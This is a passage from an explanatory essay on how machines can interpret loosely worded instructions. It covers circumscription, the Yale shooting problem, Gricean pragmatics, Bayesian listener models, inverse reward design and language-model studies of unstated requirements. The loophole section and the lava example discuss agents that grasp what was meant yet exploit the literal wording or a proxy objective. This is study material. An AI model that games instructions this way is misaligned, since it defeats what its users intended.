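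McCarthy's own method, *circumscription*, assumes that a condition holds only of the things the known facts force it to hold of. Let *A(P)* be the known facts, which mention a condition *P*, and let *A(Φ)* be the same facts with another condition Φ in place of *P*. Circumscribing *P* adds the following assumption for every Φ:

[*A(Φ)* ∧ ∀*x*(*Φ(x)* → *P(x)*)] → ∀*x*(*P(x)* → *Φ(x)*)

In words, if Φ also fits the facts, and everything that satisfies Φ satisfies *P*, then nothing else satisfies *P*.

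In the trash robot example, the owner's instruction is ∀*x*(*Trash(x)* → *Take(x)*), which requires the robot to take all the trash. We circumscribe *Take* and choose *Trash* as Φ. The first part of the assumption becomes ∀*x*(*Trash(x)* → *Trash(x)*), which is always true, and the second part is the owner's instruction, which is given. The conclusion is ∀*x*(*Take(x)* → *Trash(x)*), so the robot should take only trash and leave the laptop, even though the owner never said "only".

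But someone had to decide that the robot should take as little as possible. This is a sensible assumption for a robot that throws things away, but a bad one for a cook asked to wash all the lettuce that has soil on it, because washing clean leaves does no harm and the cook may have missed some dirt. The formula can't determine what to minimise, because that depends on what the speaker wants.

Circumscription also works with some facts that lead the closed-world assumption to a contradiction. Suppose the robot knows that either box *a* or box *b* is trash, but not which. It can't derive that *a* is trash, or that *b* is, so under the closed-world assumption both statements are false, which contradicts what the robot knows. If it circumscribes *Trash* instead, it concludes that either *a* is the only piece of trash or *b* is. McCarthy works through the same case with blocks.

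### The boat that turned out to leak

Circumscription can also be explained using *models*, the complete states of affairs that fit the known facts. In each model, the circumscribed condition is true of a certain set of things. A model is *minimal* if no other model's set is a proper subset of its own. The program accepts whatever is true in all minimal models.

Let *b* be a boat, let *Ab* stand for "abnormal", and suppose that every boat is usable unless it is abnormal:

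∀*x*(*Boat(x)* ∧ ¬*Ab(x)* → *Usable(x)*)

Three combinations fit these facts. The fourth, a normal boat that nobody can use, breaks the rule.

| *Ab(b)* | *Usable(b)* | Before news of the leak | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Minimal | Ruled out |
| True | True | Not minimal | Minimal |
| True | False | Not minimal | Minimal |

At first the only minimal model is the one in which the boat is normal, so the program concludes that the boat is usable. Then someone reports a leak and adds that a leaking boat is abnormal, which rules out that model. The other two models are now both minimal, and the boat is usable in only one of them, so the program withdraws its conclusion without adopting the opposite one. The leaking boat might still get across if a passenger bails it out with a bucket. If there is a second boat with no reported faults, the program still concludes that the second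 boat is usable.

The table compares models only by what is abnormal and lets *Usable* vary between them, as McCarthy's later versions of circumscription permit. His 1980 definition compares only models that agree on every condition except abnormality. If that definition were applied to all these facts at once, the third model would be minimal from the start, and the default would fail because the boat would never count as usable.

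A user can change such a theory by adding a sentence. McCarthy valued this property, which he called *elaboration tolerance*. Suppose there is one oar on each bank, and rowing two people takes two oars. A user can just add these facts to a suitable logical theory. Amarel's three numbers do not represent oars, so someone would have to redesign the representation to include them.

He also warned against trusting the results too far. A solver can safely assume that there is no bridge in a puzzle, because of the conventions of puzzles. If six real travellers asked for help at a riverbank, the same assumption would be only a conjecture, and a sensible adviser would check upstream for a bridge.

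### The gun that unloads itself

The frame problem seemed an obvious place to use this method. If facts normally stay true, nobody needs to write down that John is still awake after breakfast. Hanks and McDermott tested the idea on a story now known as the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person whom later authors call Fred.

Write *T(f, s)* when fact *f* is true in situation *s*, and *Result(e, s)* for the situation after event *e*. There are four axioms:

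1. *T(Alive, S₀)*. Fred is alive at the start.
2. ∀*s* *T(Loaded, Result(Load, s))*. Loading a gun makes it loaded.
3. ∀*s*[*T(Loaded, s)* → *Ab(Alive, Shoot, s)* ∧ *T(Dead, Result(Shoot, s))*]. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, which is an abnormal change.
4. ∀*f, e, s*[*T(f, s)* ∧ ¬*Ab(f, e, s)* → *T(f, Result(e, s))*]. Facts stay true unless something abnormal happens.

At least one abnormality must occur. If nothing abnormal happens during the wait, the gun is still loaded, and the shot produces the abnormality in axiom 3. That is what everybody expects, but another model also has only one abnormality:

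| After | Expected model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive |
| Waiting | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| Shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Fred stops being alive | The gun stops being loaded |

In the other model, the gun becomes unloaded without anyone touching it. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both models are minimal. A cautious program, which accepts only what is true in both, can't conclude that Fred dies. A bolder program fills the gap arbitrarily by picking one model, which Poole and Mackworth warned against, and it may pick the wrong one. This happens even though the axioms are precise and the people who wrote them intended a definite result. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic.

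### Repairs and what they cost

One repair gives priority to earlier events by preferring the model whose first abnormality comes latest. The first abnormality is the shot in the expected model and the wait in the other. The shot comes after the wait, so the expected model is preferred and Fred dies. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), from McCarthy's files, claims that his group alone had already produced two formalisms that solved the problem by giving earlier events suitable priority.

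The same preference gives a strange result when a program reasons backwards. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) discuss a variant they call the "murder mystery". Someone shoots at Fred and then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. The story leaves out whether the gun was loaded. A detective would conclude that it was, but ordinary circumscription does not yield that conclusion. Delaying abnormalities gives a worse result, since the preferred model is then one in which the gun was empty, the shot did nothing, and Fred died for no reason during the wait.

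Another repair is to write down which events cause which changes and assume there are no other causes. In the original story nothing causes the gun to unload, so it stays loaded and Fred dies. In the murder mystery only a shot from a loaded gun could have killed him, so the gun was loaded. Vladimir Lifschitz developed a treatment of this kind in 1987, and in 1990 McCarthy considered it the best so far, though he thought the results were "not yet entirely satisfactory". But someone must supply the causes, and the program will be wrong about any they leave out.

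The AI researcher Pat Hayes showed how much knowledge this could take in a set of variants on Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page*. Between loading and shooting, the gun may sit undisturbed for five minutes, lie on a table in a public place for two years, spend two years locked in a safe, or go through a 10-ton stamping mill. Nobody would count on it still being loaded after two years in a public place. Hayes asked the same questions about a red-hot branding iron, which cools in a safe even if a gun stays loaded there. Assuming that things stay as they are gives the wrong answer for the iron, so someone has to write down that hot metal cools, or find a more general law that implies it.

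A theory can also easily assume too much. On the same page, Ernest Davis describes Alice and Bob, who secretly plan a present for their sister Carol, whose birthday is in two weeks. He counts it as a weakness if a theory lets us infer that nothing else happens in those two weeks, or that Carol knows nothing at all. A program that minimises all events and all knowledge would make both mistakes.

McCarthy later admitted that he had hoped a simple theory of abnormality would be enough for all these problems, but that it "didn't work out" when he tried it. He still expected some common mechanism to work. Researchers kept looking for one. *Perceptual Reasoning*, a paper on a system called OSCAR, proposes solutions to the frame and qualification problems and to the Yale shooting problem.

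### McDermott's critique

Drew McDermott's change of mind mattered because he had helped found nonmonotonic logic. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) criticized Hayes's 1978 proposal that researchers write large amounts of common-sense knowledge in logic and study it without tying it to any particular program.

McDermott argued that this plan depends on an unstated premise, that a large part of thought is deductive. If it isn't, working out what follows from a set of axioms reveals little about what a sensible reasoner would conclude from them. He also thought researchers couldn't know when they had written enough axioms unless a program was using them. Someone who finds an empty soda cup may infer how it came to be empty, but can't deduce it, because that could have happened in many ways. Reasoning to an explanation like this is called *abduction*, and others have used it to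 work out what speakers mean.

The Yale shooting problem supports his case. Hanks and McDermott knew what they wanted to conclude, wrote natural axioms for it, and discovered only by careful analysis that the conclusion didn't follow. Such a mistake would be much harder to find among a thousand axioms.

Other researchers accepted parts of this. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott's observations. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought logic was good but that people expected too much of it. They proposed using other methods to find a line of reasoning, then using logic to show that it leads soundly to its result. This is much like having an AI write code and a verifier check it against a logical contract.

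According to notes from McCarthy's files, inferring what happened to the soda cup takes more than deduction, but deduction is still an essential part of it. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft from the same files, quotes McDermott's remark that "very few interesting inferences are deductions" and replies that the question is which inferences deduction can usefully carry out. A person who has never studied geometry may see intuitively that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but geometers later found a way to deduce this. The draft predicts that people will find a way to deduce common-sense physics too, after years of painfully slow work.

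That answers the complaint that people don't think in deductions, but not the one about knowing when to stop. Although geometers could state their subject in a few axioms, nobody has shown that the same is possible for kitchens or riverbanks. The notes also defended logic as "the only game in town" and challenged critics to find a much better method that wasn't logic in disguise. That was reasonable in 1986, but language models now handle many everyday requests without a database of hand-written axioms. People who want a proof that a program meets its specification still need logic.

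### Background that may not be a list

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle objected that what people rely on to understand a request is not a collection of propositions, so nobody could write it all down, however long they worked.

Dreyfus first made his case in a 1972 book, which he revised as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992). Part of his argument is that relying on rules leads to a regress. To decide whether a bridge matters, a program needs a rule about when bridges matter. That rule holds only in ordinary circumstances, so the program needs another rule to recognise those circumstances, and that rule will have exceptions too. In Dreyfus's view, people escape the regress because they are already involved in a situation, with bodies, skills and concerns that make some things stand out.

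Searle's example was the verb "cut", which has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". Yet someone asked to cut the grass should not stab it with a knife, and someone asked to cut the cake should not run over it with a lawnmower. Adding a sentence to rule out the lawnmower wouldn't settle the matter, because people need background to interpret that sentence too. He held that this background consists of abilities and ways of coping with the world, rather than beliefs.

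McCarthy replied briefly, acknowledging that he lacked the time and scholarship to address the full range of such arguments. He thought the examples get much of their force from the particular set of concepts that the critic happens to consider, and that anyone who presents a common-sense problem well is already on the way to formalising it. Dreyfus had claimed that computers could not tolerate ambiguity. McCarthy answered that a program could assume by default that a term is unambiguous, and split the term in two if this led to a contradiction. He later gave the example of a law against conspiring to assault a federal official. It may be unclear whether the law covers people who wrongly believe that their victim is an official, but a court can still apply it to an ordinary case.

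McCarthy agreed with Dreyfus that no context is fully general and that every context has unstated presuppositions. He concluded that a program must be able to step outside the context it is using, as scientists did when they found that the volume of a gas depends on temperature as well as pressure. Dreyfus concluded that rules could never do this. Defaults help with unstated presuppositions because they let a program act without first ruling out every exception. But the program will treat a leak as an exception only if someone has supplied facts that connect leaks with sinking, and Dreyfus's regress applies to the choice of those facts.

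The evidence is mixed on whether abilities resist being written down. McCarthy thought it clear that people don't use logic as their basic internal representation, but the logicists only needed sentences that lead to the same conclusions as a person's skill. One challenge on the *Problem Page* is to describe how a cook cracks an egg into a bowl, and to predict what happens if the bowl is made of loose-leaf paper or the egg is hard-boiled. The page links to three solutions, so the task is not hopeless, but Davis, who set it, judged that very few of the page's problems could be solved at the time without considerable simplification.

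### Testing language models on defaults

Researchers can now test whether a language model follows default rules that nobody programmed into it. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, with 20 examples of each. They used *generics*, sentences such as "birds fly" that remain true despite exceptions. One question was whether, from "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license", we can defeasibly infer that Mary isn't an adult. The expected answer was yes. An inference is *defeasible* if further information could overturn it.

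Some patterns test whether a specific rule overrides a general one, so that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly. Others test whether an exception to one default leaves other defaults in place, so that a three-legged dog still counts as hairy. Another pattern is the conflict over Nixon, where the right response is to conclude nothing about his pacifism.

Several leading models handled many of the patterns well, but results varied widely between models and between ways of asking. Telling models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among models that had scored above 75 percent without this instruction, mean accuracy fell by 11.14 percent, with a standard deviation of 15.74. The instruction may have led models to judge defaults by the standards of a proof. Most models either had trouble telling defeasible inferences from deductive ones or treated generics as universal statements,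 such as reading "boats float" as "all boats float", which allows no exception for a leaking boat.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the answers against the judgments of experts, not ordinary people. They note that people often resist some of these inferences, for instance when the individual is already an exception to another rule. A model marked wrong may therefore have answered as many people would. The study dates from August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

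The researchers gave the models every premise they needed, to separate default reasoning from knowledge of the world. A user who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash doesn't state such premises, so the model has to supply the fact that the car must be there to be washed.

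## The view that the machine should infer what the speaker meant

McCarthy's default rules describe things in the world, such as boats, guns and rooms. Another view is that the machine should also reason about the speaker and infer what they wanted when they chose their words.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought to exclude dice games when giving the order.

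The natural answer is no. The speaker may never have thought about gambling, yet the objection is fair, because most people would have known not to use dice. So what a speaker means can go beyond what the speaker has in mind. Even a machine that could read the speaker's thoughts at the moment of the order would find nothing about dice.

The jurist Francis Lieber made a similar point more than a century earlier in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*. In his example, a housekeeper gives a servant money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". The servant has to understand that the money is for the meat, not a present, that he should buy the kind the household usually makes into soup, and that he should bring back the change. Lieber thought the housekeeper could not have prevented every misunderstanding by listing these points, because each addition would itself need further explanation.

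Dreyfus used a regress of this kind against rules. Wittgenstein's answer to such a regress was that an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every imaginable one. "Stand roughly here" is inexact, but it may work perfectly well. The housekeeper needs to mention the butcher only if this servant might really go to the wrong one.

### Meaning what one never thought of

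If nothing in the speaker's mind excluded dice, something else must make the objection true. Perhaps the speaker would have said no if someone had asked about dice, or perhaps people who ask for a children's game don't usually count gambling as one.

Ordinary usage and what the speaker would say can give different answers. Suppose the speaker runs a casino and would be delighted to see the children learn dice. Teaching them dice would still be a mistake by ordinary usage. A servant who knows the family should go by what the speaker would say, while a stranger can rely only on ordinary usage.

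Sometimes neither gives an answer. Wittgenstein remarks that he couldn't accept a sharp boundary someone else drew around the word "game" as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. The speaker, if asked about poker for matchsticks, might have to decide on the spot, and might decide differently on another day. The formal statement of an underspecified task assumed a single intended reading, *i\**. Here the speaker would have been equally ready to accept several readings, so no inference can identify one of them as the right one.

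### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice, in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", started from the assumption that people in a conversation are cooperating. A listener expects a speaker to follow four kinds of maxim:

- *Quantity*: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- *Quality*: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
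- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

When a speaker's literal words seem to break a maxim, the listener looks for a possible meaning that fits the maxim. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks so.

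*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "some of the apples are red". People often take this to mean that not all the apples are red, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The speaker could add "in fact, all of them are" without contradiction, so the conclusion is defeasible, like the default assumptions that McCarthy wanted to write in logic.

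The same reasoning helps the trash robot. An owner who wanted an empty room could have said "take everything", which is shorter and clearer than "take all of the trash". The word "trash" would then have no purpose, so a cooperative listener assumes that the owner wants some things to stay.

Grice's maxims can conflict, and he gave no way to calculate which should take priority. A short instruction follows the maxim to be brief but may leave out information the listener needs. A programmer who wants a machine to use the maxims to infer what a speaker meant needs a way to compare the possible readings.

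### The cheapest explanation

In *Interpretation as Abduction* (1993), Jerry Hobbs, Mark Stickel, Douglas Appelt and Paul Martin proposed *weighted abduction*, a method that treats a text, such as McDermott's empty soda cup example, as something to explain. They held that interpreting a text means finding the set of assumptions with the lowest total penalty that, together with what the listener already knows, would make the text true.

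The program may assume any part of the text at a cost, or use a rule to replace that assumption with others that would explain it. If assuming *Q* has cost *c*, and *P₁* and *P₂* together imply *Q* by a rule with weights *w₁* and *w₂*, the program can instead assume *P₁* at cost *w₁c* and *P₂* at cost *w₂c*. Anything it can already prove has zero cost, and the cost of an assumption that explains two parts of the text is counted only once.

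In a simplified version for the trash robot, with invented numbers, accepting the owner's order without explanation has a cost of 10. One rule explains the order by assuming that the owner wants the waste gone. This assumption has a weight of 0.5, for a cost of 5. Another rule assumes that the owner wants the room empty (weight 0.6) and regards everything in it as trash (weight 0.7), for a total cost of 6 + 7 = 13. The robot chooses the explanation with the lower cost and takes only the waste.

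Now suppose the robot knows that the owner is moving out tonight and has already packed everything worth keeping. If its rules let it prove from this that the owner wants the room empty and regards what is left as trash, it no longer has to assume either. The same order now means that the robot should take everything.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If both weights in the rule about an empty room were 0.2, that explanation would have a cost of only 4 and the robot would empty an ordinary living room. One way to give the costs meaning is to set each assumption's cost to the negative logarithm of that assumption's probability. Adding the costs of independent assumptions is then the same as multiplying their probabilities, so the set of assumptions with the lowest total cost is also the most probable.

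### Bayesian speakers and listeners

Other researchers use probabilities from the start. Let *m* be something the speaker might mean and *u* the words they used. By Bayes' rule,

P(*m* | *u*) = P(*u* | *m*) P(*m*) / Σ P(*u* | *m′*) P(*m′*)

where the sum runs over every meaning *m′* that the listener considers. P(*m*) is the *prior*, the probability of that meaning before the speaker said anything. P(*u* | *m*) is the probability that a speaker who meant *m* would choose those words.

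Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of 0.95 to the meaning "discarded things only" and 0.05 to "everything". Both meanings are compatible with the literal content of "take all of the trash", because taking everything also puts all of the trash in the garbage can. If the robot checks only for this compatibility, the odds stay at 19 to 1.

The robot can do better by considering how people talk. Suppose a speaker would say "all of the trash" with probability 0.9 if they meant discarded things only, and with probability 0.1 if they meant everything. The probability of "discarded things only" becomes

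(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.855 / 0.860 ≈ 0.994

The odds have risen to 171 to 1, because a speaker who wanted everything gone could easily have said "everything". If the robot had only one cleaning command, labelled "take all of the trash", the owner would have to use it whichever wish they had. Both probabilities would then be 1, and the odds would go back to 19 to 1.

A strong prior can outweigh good evidence from the words. If the owner is moving out and the robot initially gives "discarded things only" a probability of just 0.05, the same words raise that probability to about 0.32, and "everything" remains the better guess.

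The values 0.9 and 0.1 were simply assumed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe models that derive such values with two levels of reasoning. An imaginary *literal listener* *L₀* knows only what the words literally mean. A speaker *S₁* chooses words that will lead this listener to the right meaning, and the real listener *L₁* reasons about that speaker. A simple version is

*L₀*(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) if *u* is true of *m*, and 0 otherwise

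*S₁*(*u* | *m*) ∝ *L₀*(*m* | *u*)^α

*L₁*(*m* | *u*) ∝ *S₁*(*u* | *m*) P(*m*)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the most helpful words. Take the apples, with α = 1, equal priors, and a speaker who can say only "some are red" or "all are red":

| | Some but not all are red | All are red |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after hearing "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
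| Probability that the speaker says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Real listener's belief after hearing "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If all the apples are red, "all" is twice as helpful to the literal listener as "some", so the speaker says "some" a third of the time. A listener who knows this and hears "some" moves from even odds to 3 to 1 that not all the apples are red, without any rule about the word "some".

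### When silence is not a choice

Models like this treat the speaker's words as a choice among alternatives. That can mislead a machine about things the speaker never considered. A naive listener might reason that someone who objected to dice would have mentioned them, and conclude that dice are acceptable.

Suppose the listener starts out 98 percent sure that dice are unacceptable, and that a speaker with no objection to them would not mention them. If the listener thinks an objecting speaker would have mentioned dice 95 percent of the time, silence lowers that confidence to about 71 percent. But if dice would have occurred to such a speaker only 1 percent of the time, confidence stays near 98 percent. The listener therefore needs some idea of what the speaker was thinking about, as well as what the speaker wanted.

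### Treating an objective as evidence

The same problem comes up when people write objectives as formulas. A robot designer may write a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, and have the robot look for behaviour with the highest total score. This function is a *proxy objective*, a measure that stands in for what the designer wants but may omit part of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the function as evidence from which to infer the designer's true objective, a task they call *inverse reward design*.

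In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that would produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let *w̃* be the weights that Alice wrote for each kind of terrain, *w* a possible set of true weights, and *M* the environment she was thinking of. Let *φ̃* be the average amount of each terrain that a robot following *w̃* would cross in *M*. Then

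P(*w̃* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w* · *φ̃*)

where β measures how good Alice is at choosing a reward function. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible *w*. The calculation is hard, because the robot has to compare *w̃* with the other functions Alice could have written and work out the behaviour each would have produced.

There is no lava in *M*, so the entry for lava in *φ̃* is 0, and the true weight on lava has no effect on which function Alice would write. After the calculation, the robot has learned that she prefers dirt to grass but is as unsure about lava as before, so the method doesn't treat her failure to mention lava as evidence that lava is acceptable.

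The robot must then decide how to act without knowing the value of crossing lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a cell of lava being worth −20, 0 or +20, and each step is worth −1. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, while the long route avoids lava but takes 10 steps.

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
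| Short | −24 | −4 | +16 | −4 | −24 |
| Long | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average ignores the uncertainty the robot has just worked out. They have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the long route.

The researchers tested this in simulation on small grid maps. The designer's maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The robot that inferred the true objective entered lava less often than one that took the reward function literally, even in versions with no lava detector. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as a target. For the other, it was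 because the true objective was harder to infer from these labels than from the raw sensor readings. The researchers also simulated Alice, so the tests don't show whether real designers choose reward functions as the model assumes. They planned later studies with people.

The robot's caution also has a drawback. It avoids lava only because lava is unfamiliar, so, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A trash robot built this way would leave the laptop alone, but it might also leave behind a rotting fruit it had never seen before. The person who leaves the dice in the drawer has a better reason, knowing what parents tend to think of gambling. Inverse reward design can use such knowledge only if someone builds it into the prior.

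Later work tries to reduce the uncertainty instead of just avoiding it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about designers but has the robot ask them to compare reward functions. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes asking people about the situations where the robot is least certain, and suggests that such systems need better ways to explain their uncertainty. Liu and colleagues, who described the shop with the failing checkout, have since treated users' instructions to coding agents in a similar way.

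### The babysitter and the credit card

On all of these accounts, a sensible listener will read a loose instruction more narrowly than its words require. Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in Biden v. Nebraska (2023), in which the Court struck down a student loan relief programme. Under the *major questions doctrine*, a government agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a policy of great economic or political importance. Barrett defended the doctrine by arguing that it reflects how people ordinarily understand instructions.

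In Barrett's example, a parent leaves young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an amusement park. The trip is fun, so it fits the words, but Barrett thought common sense would exclude it unless there were other clues, such as park tickets the parent had left on the counter.

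Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested whether ordinary Americans agree. They recruited 500 people online and analysed answers from the 475 who passed attention checks. Each participant read that a parent had told a babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend", and then read one of five randomly assigned responses. Participants judged whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated the response from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable). The researchers later repeated the study with 445 people.

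| What the babysitter did | Called it a violation | Called it a violation (repeat) | Mean reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film for everyone | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and bought nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |
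| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

Only 8 percent thought that the amusement park trip violated the instruction. Law professor Josh Blackman objected on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that parents usually leave specific instructions and that a road trip with a hotel would need express permission. But in the repeat study, 7 percent of parents and 10 percent of people who had hired a babysitter called the trip a violation.

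These results count against Barrett's claim about how people read instructions, but they are weaker evidence about what people think the parent meant. In the tested wording, the parent tells the babysitter to use the card, while Barrett's parent only hands it over. That probably explains why so many people called a harmless evening of card games a violation. Every version of the story also ended with the children having fun, which may have made people more willing to accept what the babysitter did.

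People also seem to judge whether someone followed an instruction differently from whether they responded to it sensibly. In the original study, 90 percent of people thought that the babysitter with the alligator had followed the instruction, but this response got the lowest rating for reasonableness. Judgments of violation correlated more strongly with judgments of literal meaning (0.67) than with judgments of purpose (0.49). A machine meant to do what its user wants should probably aim for the actions that people rate as reasonable.

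The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the repeat study, 85 percent said that the instruction authorised the amusement park trip, but only 57 percent said that an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. Two people answering the second question independently would agree only about 51 percent of the time.

Some legal scholars think the survey misses the point. Squitieri argues in *Placing Legal Context in Context* that critiques like it confuse factual context with legal context, since "ordinary meaning" is a legal concept. That argument may help defend the major questions doctrine, but it doesn't support the babysitter example as a description of everyday speech.

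### Loopholes

Studies of deliberate misunderstanding suggest that people often agree on what a speaker meant. For example, a parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child places it on the table and keeps watching the film. This is a loophole rather than a mistake only if the child knows what the parent wanted as well as what the words allow.

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that children's use of loopholes was common and varied. A workshop version, also titled *Loopholes*, reports that it begins at around age five or six. The researchers suggest that children look for loopholes when their goals conflict with a parent's but they are under pressure to cooperate. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, note earlier findings that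 both adults and children consider a loophole to have milder consequences than open refusal, and report that it seems worse when it also breaks a moral rule.

A later paper by Bridgers, Ullman and colleagues, *Loopholes*, reports three more studies. People used loopholes mostly with equals or people with authority over them. They could reliably tell a loophole from obedience and from refusal. They also expected others to use one mainly when the two sides wanted different things and refusing would have bad consequences.

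People sort the cases so reliably that they almost certainly share an idea of what the speaker wanted. But the meaning is likely to be obvious in examples of loopholes, since otherwise the listener could claim an honest misunderstanding. Parents who describe their children's loopholes are also reporting cases in which they were sure what they had meant. These studies therefore show that people agree in clear cases, but can't be used to estimate how many orders are clear.

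A machine that perfectly understands what its user meant must still act on it. Grice's maxims describe people who want to cooperate, but a listener can understand an order and still evade it. *Loopholes* recounts how Cossack cavalry in 1917, under orders to block a march of mill workers, lined up their horses and then stood still while the marchers ducked underneath, even though they knew what their officers meant.

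### Whether there is one answer

The babysitter studies suggest that people agree about some responses to an instruction and disagree about others. Nobody objected to the pizza, and more than four in five people condemned the film that only the babysitter watched. But people were divided over the card games, and over whether an ordinary reader would think the instruction allowed the amusement park. Asking more people would measure that division more precisely but wouldn't end it.

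A defender of the inference view can reply that the babysitter's job is to understand this parent, not to predict survey results. One parent may be thrilled by the trip and another horrified, and each may have been clear about it all along. This is a good reply when the machine has plenty of information about its user. With a new user, the machine has little besides the survey to go on, and its best guess about the trip could easily be wrong.

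Often the machine doesn't need to guess. A babysitter who is unsure about the amusement park can buy pizza, which is acceptable on either reading. The trash robot can leave the chairs where they are, though the owner may have to ask again. This works less well when doing nothing could also be a mistake, as with a box of leftovers that may be spoiled.

Finding the safe option still requires a good estimate of what people usually want and how they usually ask for it. The trash calculation used probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, which nobody had measured. A robot that accepts requests on any subject would need such estimates for millions of situations, far too many for people to write down by hand.

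## The view that language models have learned the defaults

If a machine could learn such estimates from existing text, nobody would have to write them down. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human text, then train it further on people's judgments of which answers are better. The model can learn from the text what people usually ask for and what usually happens next, and from the judgments which answers people find sensible. On this view, it has absorbed far more common assumptions than anyone could list, so a short instruction is enough. For example, the owner of a trash robot needn't mention laptops, because people hardly ever write about a working laptop as trash.

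Many developers already rely on models having learned the defaults. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how people typically write a *prompt*, the instructions given to a language model. They start with a short one, add an instruction for each fault they notice, and expect the model to handle the rest with common sense.

One worry is that writers, like speakers, leave out the obvious. Few texts mention that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, but many describe drivers queuing at a car wash or sitting in their cars while the brushes go round, and a model could learn the requirement from those. It is harder to predict whether the model will apply the requirement when a request doesn't mention it.

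### Requirements that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as that a travel adviser should warn about the weather. Some came from prompts that developers had published, and others from a language model that listed possible failures or looked for faults in earlier outputs. The researchers then kept any requirement that at least one of three people considered important.

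Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared equally often. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and counted a requirement as guessed if a model met it at least 98 percent of the time when the prompt omitted it.

| Unstated requirements | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Concerning format | 70.7% |
| Found in developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
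| Conditional | 22.9% |

Format requirements, such as opening with a summary, apply to almost any answer, so model developers have probably trained models to meet them. Conditional requirements apply only in some situations. A reminder about visas, for example, makes sense only for a trip abroad. The models had therefore learned what people almost always want much better than what they want in unusual circumstances. Developers who write prompts also seem to be poor judges of what they need to specify, since the models would have met about two thirds of the requirements in their prompts anyway.

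The models didn't necessarily fail their users in the cases outside the 41.1 percent, since many users may not miss a requirement that only one person in three thought important. The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, and no replication on newer models seems to have appeared. A repeat today might well give a higher figure, because o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, guessed slightly more than average, at 44.7 percent.

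### Updates and long lists

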